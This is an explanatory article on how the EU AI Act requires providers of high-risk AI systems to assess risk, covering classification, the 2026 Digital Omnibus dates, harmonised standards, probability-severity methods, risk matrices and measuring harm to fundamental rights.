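# How the EU AI Act requires providers to assess the risks of high-risk AI, before and after it reaches the market

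## The AI Act and its risk assessments in outline

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the national governments sit, adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Because it is a regulation (number 2024/1689), it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. It also binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Before the Act, regulators around the world had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. In July 2026 Parliament and the Council made the first substantive changes to the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and the high-risk rules now start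 later than planned.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, but does not specify how to combine the two.

The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights from harm. Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial. A risk is different from a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. For example, a training set with few women in it is a hazard. The harm occurs when a system trained on it turns down qualified women for jobs, and the risk depends on how probable that is and how badly it affects them.

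### The risk tiers and the two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four tiers of risk. The Commission lists nine prohibited practices in the top tier, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth, a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The next tier is high-risk systems, which companies may sell only after meeting mandatory requirements. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, so that people know, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act adds almost no requirements for the remaining systems, which make up most AI. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that developers can build into many different systems.

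"High-risk" is a legal category. A system qualifies through one of two annexes that lawmakers drew up, without anyone calculating the probability and severity of harm for that particular product.

Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third party to assess the product. The European Commission gives the example of an AI component in robot-assisted surgery. Under the new wording in the Omnibus, a component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would put someone in danger.

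For products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I, which include those on cars and civil aviation, the Act's requirements take effect only once the EU has written them into the sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery into this group. An industrial robot with an AI safety component will therefore have to meet AI requirements in the machinery regulation. The Commission must add these requirements in time for them to apply by 2 August 2028.

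Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI in areas such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration, whether or not the system is part of a physical product. For example, software that sorts job applicants' CVs is high-risk because of how employers use it. A provider may still argue that its system poses no significant risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

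Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system (or has one developed) and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a city council, the firm is the provider and the council is the deployer. The job applicants, whom the tool can harm, are neither.

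The scope of the provider's assessment depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Because the provider writes this description itself, it could leave out awkward uses. The Act therefore also requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A plausible example would be a council employee using the CV tool to choose staff for redundancy.

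### A product-safety law extended to fundamental rights

The rules for high-risk systems follow a model that the EU has used for decades for toys, lifts and machines. Lawmakers set general requirements, and before selling a product the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets them. The manufacturer can do this alone for some products, but for others it needs a notified body, an independent testing organisation that a national authority has designated. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, which allows it to sell the product throughout the EU. Market surveillance authorities can then inspect products on sale and order corrections or withdrawal. Unlike medicines, these products do not normally need a state licence before sale.

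Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act set out the requirements for high-risk AI systems. They cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Omnibus explains that these requirements address problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour and opacity, and complement the older product laws without duplicating them.

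Fundamental rights are a newer concern for product law. Earlier product rules dealt mainly with injury to people and damage to property, for which engineers have test methods and accident records. An engineer can load a lift cable until it snaps, but no equivalent test exists for discrimination or an unfair trial. The same rejection letter may be lawful or unlawful depending on the reason behind it, and a court may find that an interference with privacy was justified. Courts, data protection authorities and equality bodies decide such questions, usually after someone has complained and on the facts of the case.

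Earlier EU laws offered precedents for judging effects on rights in advance. The 2014 directive on radio equipment requires safeguards for users' personal data and privacy, and the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing before they begin. The AI Act goes further than either. Before a company sells a system, it must judge how the system may affect people's Charter rights, and it then vouches for the result with the CE marking, which is also used on toys.

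Under Article 2(13), added by the 2026 amendment, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where particular duties of the AI Act may give way to product laws with an equivalent or higher level of protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". A medical device law may well match the AI Act on patient safety, but it is harder to establish whether it offers the same protection against discrimination between groups of patients. The European Parliament and Council have made it a condition that the overall level of protection must not fall.

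### Six points at which someone must judge risk

The CV-sorting tool and the city council can serve to show the order of events, once the rules apply.

1. *Classification.* The provider works out whether its system falls under Annex I or Annex III. For a CV-sorting tool this is easy, since Annex III covers recruitment. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, and the authorities can ask to see it.

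2. *Risk management.* Under Article 9 the provider identifies the hazards, estimates the risks and takes measures to reduce them. It then judges whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after those measures, is acceptable. This work starts during development and continues for as long as the system is in use.

3. *Conformity assessment.* The firm with the CV tool checks its own compliance. Among the Annex III systems only biometric ones, such as remote face recognition, can require a notified body. For an Annex I product the provider follows the procedure in the product law concerned, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. A surgical robot with an AI component would typically go before a notified body for medical devices.

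4. *The deployer's assessment.* Before first use, the council carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 and sends the results to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private retailer that buys the same CV tool has no such duty, even though its applicants face much the same risk.

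5. *Post-market monitoring.* The provider collects and reviews experience with the system after its release, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation, and compares what it learns with its earlier estimates.

6. *Incident reports.* If an incident or malfunction leads to one of the grave harms in Article 3(49), the provider must report it to the market surveillance authority. The provider judges first whether the event qualifies, and the authority can then investigate and reach its own conclusion.

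For the CV tool, the provider makes the judgement at every point except the fourth, and an outsider examines its reasoning only if an authority asks for the file or something goes wrong. This is partly a deliberate way to limit the work of public bodies, which could hardly examine every recruitment program in Europe before its release. The quality of the provider's assessment therefore matters a great deal, because for most Annex III systems nobody else assesses the product itself before sale.

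Since the Omnibus, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has had sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, and for supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, a company that sold a CV tool based on its own large language model would report serious incidents to the AI Office, which would pass the information on to the national authority. The AI Office is also responsible for any third-party conformity assessment these systems need, but the Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies. National authorities still supervise systems in products under Annex I and several sensitive groups of systems, such as AI for critical infrastructure and the courts.

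Guidance for two of the six points is still to come. The Commission has published a draft template for the deployer's assessment, prepared with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), deployers will have to use the final version. However, the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

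### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The Omnibus, officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply six days later. The dates are now as follows.

| Date | What applies |
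|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, notified bodies, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already in application begins |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
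| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The European Parliament and Council say the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and other guidance for providers were behind schedule, as were the national authorities and the bodies that carry out conformity assessments. They argue that keeping the old date would have added compliance costs that outweighed its benefits. They also maintain that the changes do not lower the level of protection. This is largely defensible as a claim about the content of the requirements, but people who apply for a job or a loan go without that protection for another sixteen months.

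The high-risk rules will take much longer to reach some systems. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council have now clarified that this exception covers all copies of the same type and model, whenever they are sold. If a firm lawfully sells the first copy of a CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies to private employers for years without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this would include the city council's tool.

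### The missing harmonised standards

The requirements in Articles 8 to 15 leave many technical questions open, such as how a provider should test for bias or what a risk management file should contain. Harmonised standards are meant to answer them. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then lists in the Official Journal. Once a standard is listed there, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat its system as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Providers may choose not to follow the standard, but they must then show compliance in another way.

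In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. In June 2025 it moved the deadline to August 2025. They missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). At the time of that update, one harmonised standard existed and the rest, including the one on risk management, were still in development.

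The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A quality management system is a company's set of procedures for assigning responsibilities, testing and documenting its systems, and dealing with faults. Article 17 requires providers to have such procedures, and a provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with that article. The presumption does not cover the risks of any particular system, which fall under the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Companies cannot rely instead on the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001. The AI Office indicated in May 2024 that it did not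 fully match the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

The gap also affects who can do the assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, for all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are lacking. Until either standards or common specifications cover all these requirements, these manufacturers will need a notified body even if their product law would otherwise let them go without one.

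The way the standards are made is itself under review. In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more say in it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). On 27 November Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the drafting of the AI standards more transparent, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. CEN and CENELEC, which are drafting the standards for the AI Act, are private associations, and the standards affect fundamental rights as well as engineering.

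The European Parliament and Council call on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but the Omnibus does not postpone the new application dates further if this material is late again. A provider of an Annex III system would then have until December 2027 to work out from the Act's general wording what an adequate risk assessment is.

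## Combining probability and severity into one judgement

Article 3(2) does not specify how to combine probability and severity, so a provider must choose its own method to judge, for example, whether a CV-sorting tool's wrongful rejections are a bigger risk than its data leaks. Parliament's negotiating text, as Digital Policy Alert reproduces it, also defined "significant risk", adding the intensity and duration of the effects and whether they fall on one person, many people or a particular group. That definition contained no formula either, and lawmakers left it out of the final Act. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that no specific method for calculating risk appears anywhere from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines.

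### Choosing the event

A probability refers to an event, and the figure can change enormously depending on which event is meant. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. This may mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day today, in which case some rain is almost certain.

If an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a certain harm per use, and people use it a million times a year, the expected number of cases is 10 a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of a year without that harm is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.00005. The provider can truthfully report the probability of the harm as 0.001% per use, or as 99.995% for at least one case in a year.

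A single job applicant would mostly want to know the first figure. An authority overseeing the whole market needs something closer to the second. For common harms, though, the expected number of cases is more useful than the probability of at least one, which is practically 100% whether there are ten cases a year or ten thousand. Small harms can also add up in the same person. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the user sees many posts.

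Under EU product-safety law, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets out how national authorities must combine probability and severity when they report dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. An authority describes the steps that lead from a defect to an injury, gives each step a probability and multiplies these to get the probability of harm during the product's foreseeable lifetime. The method does not tell providers how to carry out their own assessments under the AI Act, and it would be awkward to apply to AI systems because a single CV-sorting tool may process a million applications, unlike a pressure cooker that serves one household. It is also unclear whether "the product" would mean one council's installation or every copy in Europe.

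### Harms that nobody has observed yet

Even when everyone agrees on the event, its probability may be hard to measure. A provider may have to go through billions of log entries, run simulations or trace effects far beyond the first user, which is expensive, especially for small companies. Some of the worst harms, such as the use of an AI system to create a bioweapon, are so rare or so new that there are no past cases to count. Statisticians call this lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that would remain even if the true probability were known.

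Suppose a provider tests its CV tool on 1,000 applications and a particular harm never occurs. A frequentist, who estimates a probability from how often something has happened, may put the harm's probability at 0. A Bayesian starts with a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the estimate after the tests is 1 in 1,002. If the prior also counts 10,000 earlier cases without harm, the same tests give an estimate of about 1 in 11,000. The Bayesian estimate avoids the implausible zero, but it depends on a prior that others can dispute.

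Gasiola and colleagues draw the contrast a little too sharply, since a careful frequentist would also report a range around the estimate of zero. The upper bound of that range (about 0.3% here, at the usual 95% confidence level) is deliberately cautious. Gasiola and colleagues note that someone might prefer the lower bound, which errs the other way, to avoid unnecessary regulation. But for a harm that has never occurred, the lower bound is zero no matter how few tests the provider has run, so a provider that relied on it would have no reason to act until somebody had been hurt.

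### Expected risk, thresholds and balancing

Severity raises a separate problem, because lost privacy and a broken arm have no common unit. If a provider has nevertheless put a number on each harm, the most straightforward way to combine the numbers is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible harmful event, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity. The assessor multiplies probability by severity for each event and adds up the results to get the average harm to expect. A system would count as high-risk if the total exceeded some threshold.

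Gasiola and colleagues also describe severity-first and probability-first approaches. A severity-first assessor sets a minimum severity and examines the probability only of harms that reach it. This saves effort because probability is often harder to estimate than severity. A probability-first assessor starts with a minimum probability instead. The order matters because it can change which harms are excluded. Suppose a CV tool has a 0.1 probability of sending an applicant a late reply, with a severity of 10, and a 0.0001 probability of leaking applicants' health data, with a severity of 10,000. A severity-first assessor could exclude the late reply, while a probability-first assessor could exclude the leak.

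| Method | Late reply | Leaked health data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected risk | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1 | Equal |
| Severity-first (minimum severity 1,000) | Below the minimum | Above the minimum | The leak ranks higher |
| Probability-first (minimum probability 0.01) | Above the minimum | Below the minimum | The late reply ranks higher |

Real data can produce much larger differences. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, collected figures on twelve infections that blood transfusions can pass on in Canada. They gave Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100 and HIV a severity of 100,000. The frequency among blood donors was 0.9 for Epstein-Barr and 0.000001 for HIV. Multiplying severity by frequency gives 90 for Epstein-Barr and 0.1 for HIV, so a blood service that used expected risk alone would rank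 HIV far down its list. An extreme but improbable harm can therefore come out as minimal, which Gasiola and colleagues call a blind spot of expected risk.

The severity-first approach also has a weakness, because it leaves out any harm just below the minimum severity, however many people suffer it. A provider of a widely used system could therefore overlook small, frequent harms that add up.

Gasiola and colleagues favour a balancing analysis, which also takes account of benefits and costs. The assessor weighs the expected risk of the unregulated system against the benefits of its purpose, then considers how far a legal measure would reduce the risk, and at what cost to providers, deployers and regulators. The right classification is the lowest one that brings the balanced risk down to an acceptable level. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical and safety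 purposes, although the intrusion on the employee may be just as serious in those cases.

This is a plausible account of how lawmakers decide what to ban and what to regulate. It fits Article 3(2) less well, because that article's definition of risk mentions neither benefits nor costs. If the provider of a CV tool deducted the benefits before writing down the risk, nobody reading the file could tell a harmless tool from a harmful one that saves employers a lot of money. A provider would do better to record the risk first and argue about the benefits separately.

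Assessors can also judge risk without a score. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a qualitative method that starts from a general scenario, such as AI in law enforcement, and works down to specific ones, such as facial recognition or predictive policing. For each scenario, the assessor identifies the legal obligations and rights at stake, and resolves conflicts between rights by asking whether the interference is proportionate. The conclusions are "defeasible", meaning that new facts can overturn them. For example, a council might conclude that a CV-screening tool treats disabled applicants fairly, then withdraw that conclusion after learning that the tool marks people down for gaps in employment.

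This is closer to how a court reasons about rights than multiplying probability by severity is. But it gives little help to a provider that has found forty risks and must choose five to work on this year. Ferrigno and colleagues leave the formal model and the algorithms to future work.

### Whether the Act puts severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly takes a severity-first approach. Their main evidence is the list of prohibited practices in Article 5. Under a pure expected-risk approach, a practice that could gravely affect rights but is very unlikely to do so would count as a mild risk. Yet the Act bans the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, without any test of how probable the harm is. Some other prohibitions mention probability, such as the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities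 and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Gasiola and colleagues treat probability in these cases as a second test that follows the judgement on severity.

They interpret Annex III the same way, arguing that lawmakers listed only uses with severe effects and that a provider can then avoid the high-risk category under Article 6(3) if the harm is improbable. They add that legal scholars and the Council of Europe also tend to treat probability as secondary when assessing interference with rights.

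The biometric example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ban is compatible with both approaches. A system that compares every passer-by's face with a police list interferes with each person's privacy, so the probability of that harm is close to 1, and an expected-risk calculation would also give a high result.

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 52 Classification and regulation of high-risk AI systems*, part of the Act's preamble, stand-alone systems should count as high-risk if they pose a high risk of harm in light of their intended purpose, considering both severity and probability. The recital doesn't put severity first either. The same criteria apply to any future changes the Commission makes to the list of high-risk systems.

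*Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the Commission add a use to Annex III if its risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria. Several concern severity, such as how intense the harm is, how many people it could affect and whether it is reversible. Others bear on probability, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm and whether a human can override it. The article assigns no weights to the criteria and sets no minimum severity. Because the Commission compares risks, a milder harm could in principle qualify if it were much more common.

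Some of the wording supports Gasiola and colleagues. Under the reversibility criterion, harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, which increases its severity. The Commission must also consider the size and likelihood of a system's benefits, which supports their balancing analysis, at least for changes to Annex III. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, a listed system may pose no significant risk either because it does not materially influence a decision or because it does not cause substantial harm. The second reason concerns severity, so Article 6(3) is more than a probability test for uses that have already passed a severity test.

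It is fair to say that the prohibitions put severity first, but doubtful that Annex III does, because the Commission has to consider both severity and probability from the start. Neither Article 7 nor the recitals prescribe the order in which a provider considers them in its own risk management. Starting with severity is still sensible when the probability is largely unknown, as long as the provider assesses frequent minor harms afterwards. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* similarly proposes adjusting the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of a risk.

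### Risk matrices and Cox's criticism

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating risk. This is a table with categories of probability on one axis, categories of severity on the other, and a rating, often a colour, in each cell. The assessor only has to choose a row and a column. Hospitals, waterworks and armed forces use such tables, and a provider without a harmonised standard to follow may well do the same.

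In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found serious faults in the mathematical properties of risk matrices. A matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the matrix splits each scale at 0.5. Low probability with low severity is green, high with high is red, and the two mixed cells are amber. A harm with a probability of 0.45 and a severity of 0.45 falls in the green cell, and its expected harm (probability times severity) is 0.2025. A harm with a probability of 0.55 and a severity of 0.05 falls in an amber cell, although its expected harm is only 0.0275, less than a seventh as large.

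Such errors become systematic when more severe harms are less frequent. Vatanpour and colleagues explain Cox's example, in which frequency equals a constant minus severity. If the constant is 0.75, every harm in the green cell has an expected value of at least 0.125 and every harm in the amber cells has less than that. The matrix then gets every comparison between green and amber backwards. Tossing a coin would give better results, and Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

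Many AI risk files will probably list frequent minor harms and rare severe ones, the combination on which a risk matrix performs worst. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management itself tends to make serious harms rarer. A provider that has dealt with its most serious hazards first will therefore be left with this combination.

Matrices are also coarse. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk, because each must judge what "likely" or "severe" means.

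Better colouring cannot remove the ranking errors entirely. Points with the same expected harm lie on a curve that slopes down across the table, while the cell borders are horizontal and vertical, so the two can never coincide. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a 2009 post on the blog Eight to Late, explains the three conditions Cox set for the colouring: every red risk should be greater than every green one, a small increase should not turn green directly into red, and equal risks should, as far as possible, have the same colour at the two extremes. Cox showed that only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. The left column and bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow.

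The result looks odd to someone who puts severity first. If the scales have equal divisions, the bottom row covers all probabilities up to one in three, so a harm of the greatest possible severity with a 30% chance of occurring would be green. This follows from treating probability multiplied by severity as the true size of a risk. Cox's theorem is good evidence that a matrix is a poor substitute for multiplication, but someone who thinks multiplication undervalues catastrophes need not accept the colours the theorem prescribes.

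### What defenders of matrices reply

Part of the problem lies in the evenly divided scales. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic ones, on which each category might cover values ten times as large as the one before. These can distinguish better between risks of very different sizes. They also turn the curves of equal expected harm into straight diagonals, which a table can follow in steps. The Safety Gate method comes close to this with its own grid:

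| Probability over the product's lifetime | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm | Life-threatening harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
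| Above 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

From moderate harm upwards, each step in severity makes up for a tenfold drop in probability, much as it would if the authority calculated expected risk by multiplying the two. But minor harm is never rated "serious", even when it is practically certain. If a product can cause harm in several ways, the authority rates each scenario separately and the highest rating counts. The expected-risk formula would add the scenarios together, but the grid does not, so a product with ten medium risks is still rated medium.

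Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's criticism on their transfusion data. More severe infections were indeed much less frequent (the rank correlation was −0.81), and the low-risk category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But among the twelve real infections, the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It made errors only when the researchers added four artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that organisations should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but should not follow them automatically. This is only limited reassurance, because the data contained hardly any risks above the lowest category and the researchers had assigned the severity scores by judgement.

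Practitioners tend to object that Cox judges matrices on a task they should not be used for. The risk consultant Talbot (2023), in *Yet another article about risk matrices*, says that hardly anyone uses a two-by-two matrix, and that a competent assessor studies the threats before filling in a matrix and evaluates the results afterwards. Talbot also thinks it is a mistake to multiply the ratings at all. For routine tasks, such as planning a business trip, a matrix takes little effort and is good enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them as a quick way to direct attention to the most significant issues. Talbot's argument that many successful organisations use matrices is weak, since they might have done just as well without them.

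Cox concluded that organisations should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements behind them. The explanation matters because readers do not always understand a matrix better than plain text. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports this finding from two online experiments with 2,699 people in total. Participants understood unevenly spaced scales better when the labels showed the real increases (1, 5, 25 and so on) instead of counting 1, 2, 3. A provider that uses a logarithmic matrix should therefore print the actual probabilities on it.

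A matrix can help a provider sort a long list of hazards and start a discussion about them. It is a poor basis for deciding between two risks in neighbouring cells, so the provider should use the underlying estimates instead.

### Risk hacking

These choices let a provider make its system look safer than it is, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The provider can pick the definition, data or method that produces the lowest score, and so may avoid the high-risk category or some of the work that comes with it.

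The choice of event may be the easiest way to do this. The harm with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per use is a low risk on the Safety Gate grid if its severity is moderate. If the event is defined instead as at least one such harm across a million uses, its probability is above 50% and the same harm becomes a serious risk, although the system has not changed.

A provider can also limit the data it collects. Gasiola and colleagues warn that an assessor who assigns zero probability to harms that have never been observed has an incentive to collect as little data as possible. A provider that does collect the data can still report the lower bound of its probability estimate, or choose a prior that makes the harm look improbable.

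Splitting a risk into parts can also lower its rating. If a provider breaks the path from a hazard to a harm into many small steps and slightly underestimates the probability of each, the product can become very small. The Safety Gate rules guard against this by allowing no more than five steps and requiring the shortest path to the harm. They offer less protection when a provider splits the harm itself. Suppose a CV tool has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a moderate harm to women who apply for jobs, which the grid rates as high. A provider could divide this into ten equally probable scenarios, one for each occupation. Each would then have a probability of 1 in 5,000 and a medium rating, and because only the highest rating counts, the overall rating would be medium too. The split would make no difference under the expected-risk formula, since the ten parts add up to the same total.

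Gasiola and colleagues infer the danger from providers' incentives and do not report any cases, though few could exist before the high-risk duties apply. Providers may also give a low score without bad faith, because software engineers routinely measure errors per request and may do the same in the risk file.

Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, since no single one suits every case. A provider would then have to show estimates both per use and per year, and an authority could see how much they differ. This would work better if someone other than the provider chose the interpretations. The planned harmonised standard on risk management could specify which event to count, over what period, and how to treat harms that have not yet occurred. Otherwise, an authority comparing two CV tools may find that one provider has counted harm per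 application and the other per year.

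## Measuring the severity of harm to fundamental rights

Every method of combining probability and severity, from expected risk to a simple matrix, needs an estimate of severity. For physical injuries, a provider can use an existing scale. Trauma doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for a minor injury to 6 for one that is currently untreatable, and the Safety Gate grid sorts injuries into four levels. There is no accepted scale for a loss of privacy or for unequal treatment, although the AI Act requires providers to assess both.

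### Why injuries have a scale and rights do not

Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, name medicine as the only field besides economics in which people can quantify harm effectively. Two doctors who look at the same X-ray of a broken arm will usually agree about the injury. Hospitals also keep records of earlier patients with the same injury, so researchers can check a severity score against deaths, treatment times and lasting disability.

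Harm to privacy leaves less evidence to examine. Gasiola and colleagues point out that when someone monitors or exposes a person's data, the harm may be a loss of control, fear of later misuse or more cautious behaviour. For example, a job applicant loses some freedom, which no log file shows, if they stop writing about an illness online in case employers' software reads the posts.

Severity also depends on who judges it. An employer may see an automated rejection as routine, while an applicant who has already received fifty may not. The European Court of Human Rights considers both the perception of the person bringing the case and what is objectively at stake. But people can't judge a harm they don't know about. Malgieri and Santos repeat an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which a platform's users feel safe because it promises to anonymise their data. If the anonymisation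 is faulty, outsiders can identify the users without their knowledge.

Effects on rights are also hard to trace. If a CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects a candidate, she might have failed the interview anyway, or kept the job for twenty years. To add up the harm, a provider would have to follow what happened to the people its system rejected, who could number in the millions for a widely used system.

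Providers have no common unit for comparing a lost job with a leaked medical record. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission said it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Providers also cannot assume that bodily harm is the most serious kind. According to Malgieri and Santos, the EU Court of Justice held in a 2024 data protection case that physical injury is not by its nature more serious than non-material damage.

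### The €400 award in Bindl v Commission

Courts sometimes award money for intangible harm. In March 2022 Bindl, a man living in Germany, registered for an event through a European Commission website using the "Sign in with Facebook" option. The link sent his IP address to Meta in the United States. At the time, the Commission had not found that the US protected Europeans' data adequately, and it had no other safeguard in place. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) reports that the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, ordered the Commission to pay him €400 for "some uncertainty" about what was happening to his data.

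The award shows that a breach can cause harm without costing the victim any money, but it is much less useful as a measure of severity. Bindl asked for €400 and received exactly that, so the figure does not show whether the court would have valued his loss more highly. He also claimed €800 for an alleged infringement of his right of access to information, but the court awarded nothing because it found no damage. A provider that used damages to measure severity would count a breach as zero if it upset no particular person.

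According to IAPP's *Liability for non-material damage under the GDPR*, Bindl argued that he had lost control over his data and that US intelligence services might gain access to it. Nobody could work out from the €400 how much worse the harm would have been if an intelligence service had read the data. Multiplying the sum by the number of users would not help much either. If 100,000 people had used the same link, the total would be €40 million, but this would assign the same amount to someone who was frightened and someone who did not care, and would leave out any loss of public trust in official websites.

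### The objection that rights are not quantities

A court that awards compensation for a past wrong does not allow a company to commit the same wrong again for €400 per person. Some legal scholars object for this reason to treating rights as quantities. Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whose argument Malgieri and Santos discuss, maintain that fundamental rights rest on human dignity and mark moral boundaries, and that they are not tangible objects or natural phenomena. Someone who thinks of privacy as a boundary will ask whether a system crosses it, and a large benefit to the employer does not change the answer.

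Raphaël Gellert, another legal scholar, has proposed that a "risk to a right" should mean the risk of breaking data protection law. An assessor would then estimate how likely a violation is and would not have to measure its severity. Gellert, Niels van Dijk and Kjetil Rommetveit also warned that merging risks with rights could change the meaning of both in unpredictable ways. Mireille Hildebrandt notes that a court can find that someone has violated a right without any proof of harm.

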